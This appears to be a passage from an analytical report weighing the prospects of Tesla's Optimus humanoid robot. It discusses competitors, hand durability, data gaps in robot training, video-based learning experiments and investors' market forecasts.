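Agility offers the clearest comparison. In December 2025 the technology site TechSpot reported that the company had deployed hundreds of its Digit robots to pick up and carry items in warehouses, with customers including Amazon and the car-parts supplier Schaeffler. Tesla still lacks the outside customers and definite task that Agility had a year ago. The report does not give Digit's hours, its failure rate or how often people have to step in, so it does not show that the robots pay for themselves. *The Humanoid Robot Delusion* (Dotan, 2026) is more critical, describing Agility's humanoids as still under development after a decade.

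Other well-funded companies had achieved less by early 2026. Figure had a $39 billion valuation but had not deployed its robots at scale, according to Dotan. The start-up 1X was offering its household humanoid Neo for $20,000, or $500 a month, but told him the robot would not ship in February, when testers had expected it.

People who build robots for a living have been more cautious than their investors. Agility's Velagapudi said in late 2025 that moving boxes in controlled settings was feasible but that a robot butler was not yet feasible, because current systems were too unreliable for complex jobs. At the Humanoids Summit in Mountain View, California, that December, Kaan Dogrusoz, who leads Weave Robotics, compared two-legged humanoids to the Newton, Apple's handheld computer of the 1990s, which failed before smartphones succeeded with the same idea. Nicolaus Radford, the chief executive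 of Persona AI, called for realistic "adoption timelines" and said that help in the home was far beyond current robots. His company is developing a robot for a shipbuilder to do welding, a dangerous job that employers struggle to fill.

Dogrusoz has a rival product to promote, since Weave's robots fold laundry in San Francisco laundromats. Velagapudi's caution is more credible because Agility sells humanoids and would gain from higher expectations. None of them claimed that humanoids would never work, and the Newton comparison implies that something like them eventually will.

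Only about $20 of every $100 that companies spend on deploying robots buys the machine, according to Ani Kelkar, a partner at the consulting firm McKinsey. The rest, which demonstrations leave out, goes on installing the robot and protecting people from it. If the same proportions held for a $100,000 humanoid, deploying it would cost $500,000. Cutting the robot's price to $30,000 would then reduce the total by only 14%, unless the other costs fell too. They might, because humanoids are much lighter than most industrial robots, but Brooks argues that a humanoid needs safeguards of its own because it can fall on someone.

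### What financial analysts doubt

Gordon Johnson of GLJ Research, one of Tesla's harshest critics on Wall Street, predicted in December 2025 that the company would sell no Optimus robots in 2026. With less than a month of the year left, he is almost certainly right. Tesla had reported no revenue from the robot by October, as 易 noted, and its first outside deliveries are still about a year away. The forecast contradicted Musk's earlier promises, but it was no longer bold by late January, when Tesla itself planned only to start production before the end of the year. Johnson's success is therefore weak evidence about whether Optimus will sell in 2028.

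Not all established research firms have been sceptical. After Tesla's January 2026 results, the investment research firm Morningstar raised its estimate of what a Tesla share is worth. Its *Tesla Earnings* highlighted the company's plans to expand its robotaxi service and begin mass-producing humanoids by the end of the year, although Musk had said on the results call that Optimus was not in material use. Tesla started production in the autumn, but it is not clear that this was mass production.

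Cost is another reason for doubt. Investors and executives quoted Dotan $100,000 or more for a humanoid, at least five times the price of under $20,000 that Musk guessed in 2022. Tesla now expects to get much closer to his figure, but it has not published a cost for the robots it is building.

Timing also affects what the shares are worth, even for an investor who is sure that Optimus will succeed. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a two-year delay would cut the present value of the robot's future profits by 17%, and a ten-year delay by 61%.

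## How Tesla and its supporters answer

Musk and his engineers now agree with sceptics that Optimus's hand is unfinished, that the robot could wear out too quickly and that Tesla lacks the data to train it. They disagree with the sceptics about how long these problems will last, and they still think a general-purpose robot should have a human shape.

### The human shape

To automate fifty different manual jobs with special-purpose machines, a factory owner may need to have fifty designs engineered and installed. A single humanoid design that could use the existing tools and workbenches would replace them all, and the owner could move a robot to another job when the work changed. A low price would depend on making the robot in huge numbers. 易 counts Tesla's experience of mass production and cost control among the company's advantages, but adds that Tesla has yet to show how much of it carries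 over to humanoids.

In the CNN story on KSL, Scaringe objects that the human body evolved for reasons unrelated to factories, and that copying it creates more problems than it solves. Each degree of freedom (each independent way a joint can move) requires "a motor, an actuator, a gearbox and a motor drive". He thinks a factory robot needs neither a spine nor legs.

His argument applies even more strongly to hands. The hand Tesla unveiled in 2024 has 22 degrees of freedom, twice as many as the one before, according to 박. A pair therefore has 44, and if each independently had a 1% chance of breaking in a given month, about 36% of the robots would need a hand repaired every month. The market research firm TrendForce, which 박 cites, expects hands to make up 20 to 30% of a humanoid's hardware cost in the long run.

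The head of another robotics company, who spoke to CNN anonymously, called walking on two legs "quite inefficient" and recommended wheels for flat floors and four legs for rough ground. The executive may have a rival robot to sell, as Scaringe does, but the case for wheels in a factory depends on the floor being flat, which anyone can check.

Tesla can reply that mass production would make the extra motors cheap. That is a good reason to build one standard design, but it could have wheels. A wheeled base with two arms could use most of the same tools and workbenches, and a company could make a million of those too. Legs are most useful where there are stairs, especially in homes, but Tesla plans to sell to industry first.

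### The hand

Musk promised Tesla investors on a results call that Optimus would have "human and then superhuman dexterity", according to a transcript. 박 recalls him saying in autumn 2025 that the hand and forearm were harder to develop than the rest of the robot combined. A human-sized hand has little room for motors, so Tesla puts them in the forearm and moves the fingers with artificial tendons.

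A year later the hand was still the main problem. On the October 2026 call, an analyst asked where the design was still changing. An Optimus engineer named the hand and some custom gears whose reliability still worried the team, Lambert reported. Musk agreed about the hand. The fingers have to be soft enough to pick up delicate objects but tough enough for constant use, and their sensors have to survive the contact. Human skin heals when it wears, but a robot that grasped something every ten seconds for 20 hours a day would make about 2.6 million grasps a year with the same fingertips.

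Tesla also has trouble manufacturing the hands, which were among the production-line problems that The Information reported in September 2026 in *Tesla's Optimus Hits Snags in Hands, Suppliers as Scale-Up Begins*.

Musk nevertheless expects to solve the robot's remaining problems around the end of 2027. He has some grounds for optimism. According to 易, Tesla has largely settled the electromechanical design except for the hand, which its engineers can now concentrate on, and the company is building enough robots to learn which parts break first. It also plans to put its AI5 chip in the robot around April 2027, which would give the software more computing power but would not reduce wear on the fingers.

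However, to show that a hand lasts a year, Tesla has to use it for a year or speed up the wear in a laboratory, which may miss some of the damage that real work does. If engineers are still changing the hand in early 2027, they will not have time for a full year of ordinary use before the first deliveries. Musk's date would be easier to believe if he said how many hours the current hand lasts.

Musk has conceded much of the sceptics' case about hardware. He agrees with Brooks that hands are the hardest part, and he wants sensors in them. He has not accepted Brooks's ten-year timeline or his view that video is the wrong training material. Adding sensors to a robot's hands would not settle the disagreement over video, because footage of a person's hands would still not record what they feel.

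Lambert points out that every humanoid company is struggling with hands, durability and AI. He thinks the Chinese car maker XPeng and the Hyundai-owned robot maker Boston Dynamics are at least as far along as Tesla, although Musk says nobody is close. If Lambert is right, Tesla is late mainly because the problem is hard, as the sceptics have been saying.

### Video and the Optimus Academy

In 1988 Hans Moravec, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, observed that computers could match adults on intelligence tests more easily than they could match a one-year-old at walking and grasping. Sceptics take this as a warning that walking and grasping are hard for robots. *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), by Physical Intelligence, an American start-up that builds AI models for robots, offers the more hopeful explanation that the difficulty comes from a shortage of data.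 People cannot explain how they hold a pencil, so engineers cannot program a robot to do it, but a robot could learn it from enough examples.

Tesla had made video of people its main source of examples by September 2025, when Brooks criticised the plan. In July 2026, according to 易, Elluswamy listed three kinds of data: observation of Tesla's factory workers, demonstrations by a specialist team, and internet video of people handling objects. Stanciuc noted an October report by Business Insider that trainers at Fremont were recording tasks with helmet cameras. A helmet camera records roughly what a robot's head camera would, and the trainer can work with bare hands instead of struggling with remote controls.

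Elluswamy compared the workers with the cars that supply data for Tesla's driving software, calling them "a broad fleet of humans giving us data", according to PYMNTS's *Tesla Says Optimus Is the First Robot That Learns by Watching* (2026). But a car can record how its driver steers and presses the pedals, and the driving software uses the same controls. A film of a worker contains no motor commands, so the robot has to work out which ones would produce the same result.

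The Optimus Academy is Tesla's best answer to this. After watching people, the robots would practise tasks themselves, which Elluswamy and Musk call self-play. They would learn partly by reinforcement learning, in which software scores each attempt and makes the actions that led to success more likely next time. A practising robot can record its motor commands and whatever its hand sensors measure, so the Academy could supply the information about forces that Brooks says video lacks.

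Musk compares the process to a toddler learning through play, but by his own account Optimus lacks a toddler's sensitive, self-repairing skin. Practice is also slower for a robot than for a program that plays a board game, because a computer can reset the board instantly and the rules determine who won. If a robot spills a bowl of rice, someone has to sweep it up, refill the bowl and decide how to score the attempt. Tesla can do some of the practice in simulation, where spills don't need cleaning up.

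Tesla should be able to afford 20,000 robots. At $100,000 each, the low end of Prof G Media's estimate, they would cost $2 billion, which is less than Tesla spent on research in the third quarter of 2026.

### The 100,000-year data gap

The best-known estimate of the data shortage comes from *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (2025) by Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley. He writes that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model, a language model that can also interpret pictures. A robot learning the same way needs video paired with motor commands. The largest reported collection held about one year's worth. Many people and robots working together took just under a year to make it, and at that rate robots would need about 100,000 years to catch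 up.

Goldberg doubts that simulation or YouTube videos will soon provide a shortcut for teaching robots to handle objects. Simulation can teach a robot to fly, walk or do a backflip, but gripping an object depends on friction and tiny changes of shape that nobody can model accurately. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but software cannot yet recover the exact positions of fingers and objects from two-dimensional images.

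The figure of 100,000 years assumes that data collection won't speed up, but Tesla plans to collect data much faster. If 20,000 robots practised for 20 hours a day, with four hours left for charging and repairs, they would produce about 16,700 robot-years of data every year and reach 100,000 in six years.

| Robots practising 20 hours a day | Robot-years of data per year | Time to reach 100,000 robot-years |
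|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8,300 | 12 years |
| 20,000 | 16,700 | 6 years |
| 100,000 | 83,000 | 14 months |
| 1,000,000 | 833,000 | 6 weeks |

These times depend on the robots working for years, but Tesla is still making sure that they last longer than a month. The robots also have to practise very different tasks, since 20,000 of them folding the same shirt would soon stop learning anything new. Finally, the target is based on Goldberg's reader reading around the clock. If he meant eight hours a day, the target would be a third as large and 20,000 robots would reach it in two years.

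The biggest assumption is that an hour of robot practice is as useful for training as an hour of reading. It may be less useful, because much of the practice will be failed attempts, while people wrote the text to inform each other. But robots may need far less data than language models did, because they can start from a model that can already identify a cup and its purpose.

Even if all 20,000 robots started work at the Academy on 1 January 2027, they would collect only a sixth of the 100,000 years of data by the end of that year. Tesla would also need about 15 months to build that many robots at 300 a week. Tesla's date therefore depends on robots needing much less data than Goldberg's comparison implies.

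Goldberg expects end-to-end learning to produce general-purpose robots eventually, which puts him closer to Musk than to Brooks on whether the method can work. Musk and Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, expect such robots within a few years, according to The Robot Report. Goldberg would rather combine learning with older engineering methods, so that robots can do narrow jobs reliably enough to earn money now and collect data as they work. His company, Ambi Robotics, has sorted more than 100 million packages this way and gathered 22 years of data in four years. Its machines still drop a package a few times an hour, and a person then helps.

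Goldberg has an obvious interest in recommending this approach. An Academy of 20,000 robots would also collect 22 years' worth of data in about half a day. But Ambi's customers pay for the work that produces its data, and Ambi can judge its robots by how well they handle the packages.

### Experiments with video and touch

Tesla's plan would seem much more plausible if robots could learn from recordings of people and do delicate work with little or no sense of touch. Physical Intelligence published two relevant experiments in December 2025.

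Physical Intelligence examined how its models become able to apply lessons from human video to robot tasks as they grow. In posts that LunarCrush collected, the company said it had compared how a model internally represents images of people and images of robots. With more pre-training, the broad training that comes before a model learns specific tasks, the two representations became more alike, until the model began to represent human videos much like robot demonstrations.

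This supports Elluswamy's claim that a robot can learn by watching, although a resemblance inside a model does not measure how often a robot succeeds. The result also weakens one argument for a human shape. Elluswamy says a robot with a human form can learn from human video, but Physical Intelligence's robots have grippers. If a large enough model can learn from video of human hands how to use a gripper, the robot does not need a human body to learn from people.

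For the second experiment, published on 22 December, the company tried the household tasks that Holson had set. It had already trained its model on a wide range of robot data, and it gave the model a little extra training for each task, using less than nine hours of new data in most cases. The robots succeeded in 52% of attempts on average and completed 72% of the steps. The company gave the same extra training to an ordinary vision-language model with no robot pre-training, which never succeeded and completed 9% of the steps. According to Scientific American, Holson thought home robots were 15 years away when he set the tasks.

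The comparison between the two models is the best evidence for something like the Optimus Academy. If broad experience on robots lets a model learn a new household task from one day's data, Tesla may not need 100,000 years of practice before Optimus becomes useful. But the success rate is still far too low for a home or a factory. A robot that succeeded 52% of the time at each of five chores would complete all five without a failure about 4% of the time. The company said it had not tried everything to make the robots reliable.

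Brooks's argument about touch is also weaker because robots without force sensors can spread peanut butter with a knife, which takes a delicate and steady push. But companies usually collect this kind of data by teleoperation, and the recordings contain some information about force. If the operator tells the gripper to close further than the object allows, the gripper squeezes, and a robot trained on the recordings can copy the squeeze without measuring it. Film of a human hand contains no such commands, so the result supports the Academy more than the helmet cameras.

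The grippers did well, which fits Goldberg's view, in The Investor's Podcast's *The Real Robotics Timeline w/ Ken Goldberg*, that simple grippers often outperform human-like hands. But they failed at two tasks where fingers would have helped. One gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve, and another could not peel an orange without a metal tool. Physical Intelligence does not count the orange as a success because using the tool broke Holson's rules, though the widely quoted total of 11 tasks probably includes it.

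Neither experiment compared the same robot with and without touch. A direct test of Brooks's argument would be to train one hand twice on the same tasks, with and without touch signals, and count the failures. Suitable hardware exists. Sharpa, a robot maker in Singapore, builds a human-sized hand with 22 degrees of freedom, and each fingertip has a tiny camera and more than 1,000 points that sense contact. Brooks gives a similar number of receptors for a human fingertip, though similar numbers do not mean equal sensitivity. In January 2026, 박 watched a Sharpa robot pick single cards from a deck to play a game with visitors at a trade show in Las Vegas, but nobody there could tell whether it needed the touch sensors to do so.

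### The investors' case

An investor can accept most of these doubts and still buy Tesla shares. If the humanoid market grows as large as Barclays and Morgan Stanley forecast, even a small chance that Tesla succeeds is valuable. For example, a 10% chance of owning a business worth $2 trillion is worth $200 billion, before any discount for the years it might take.

But these forecasts cover potential spending on humanoids from every maker. If Tesla won a fifth of the $200 billion market that Barclays predicts for 2035, it would take in $40 billion a year, less than half its present revenue. The whole market would then have to grow by 24% a year for 15 years to reach the $5 trillion that Morgan Stanley forecasts for 2050. TrendForce expects companies to sell just over two million humanoids worldwide in 2030, while Tesla wants to eventually build 11 million a year in Fremont and Texas alone.

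The market could also grow as the banks predict while Optimus fails, if customers preferred a competitor's robot or one with wheels. If a forecast is based on robot makers' production plans, citing it to support those plans is circular. None of these figures helps an investor judge whether Tesla's chance of success is 1%, 10% or 50%, because that depends on whether the robot works.
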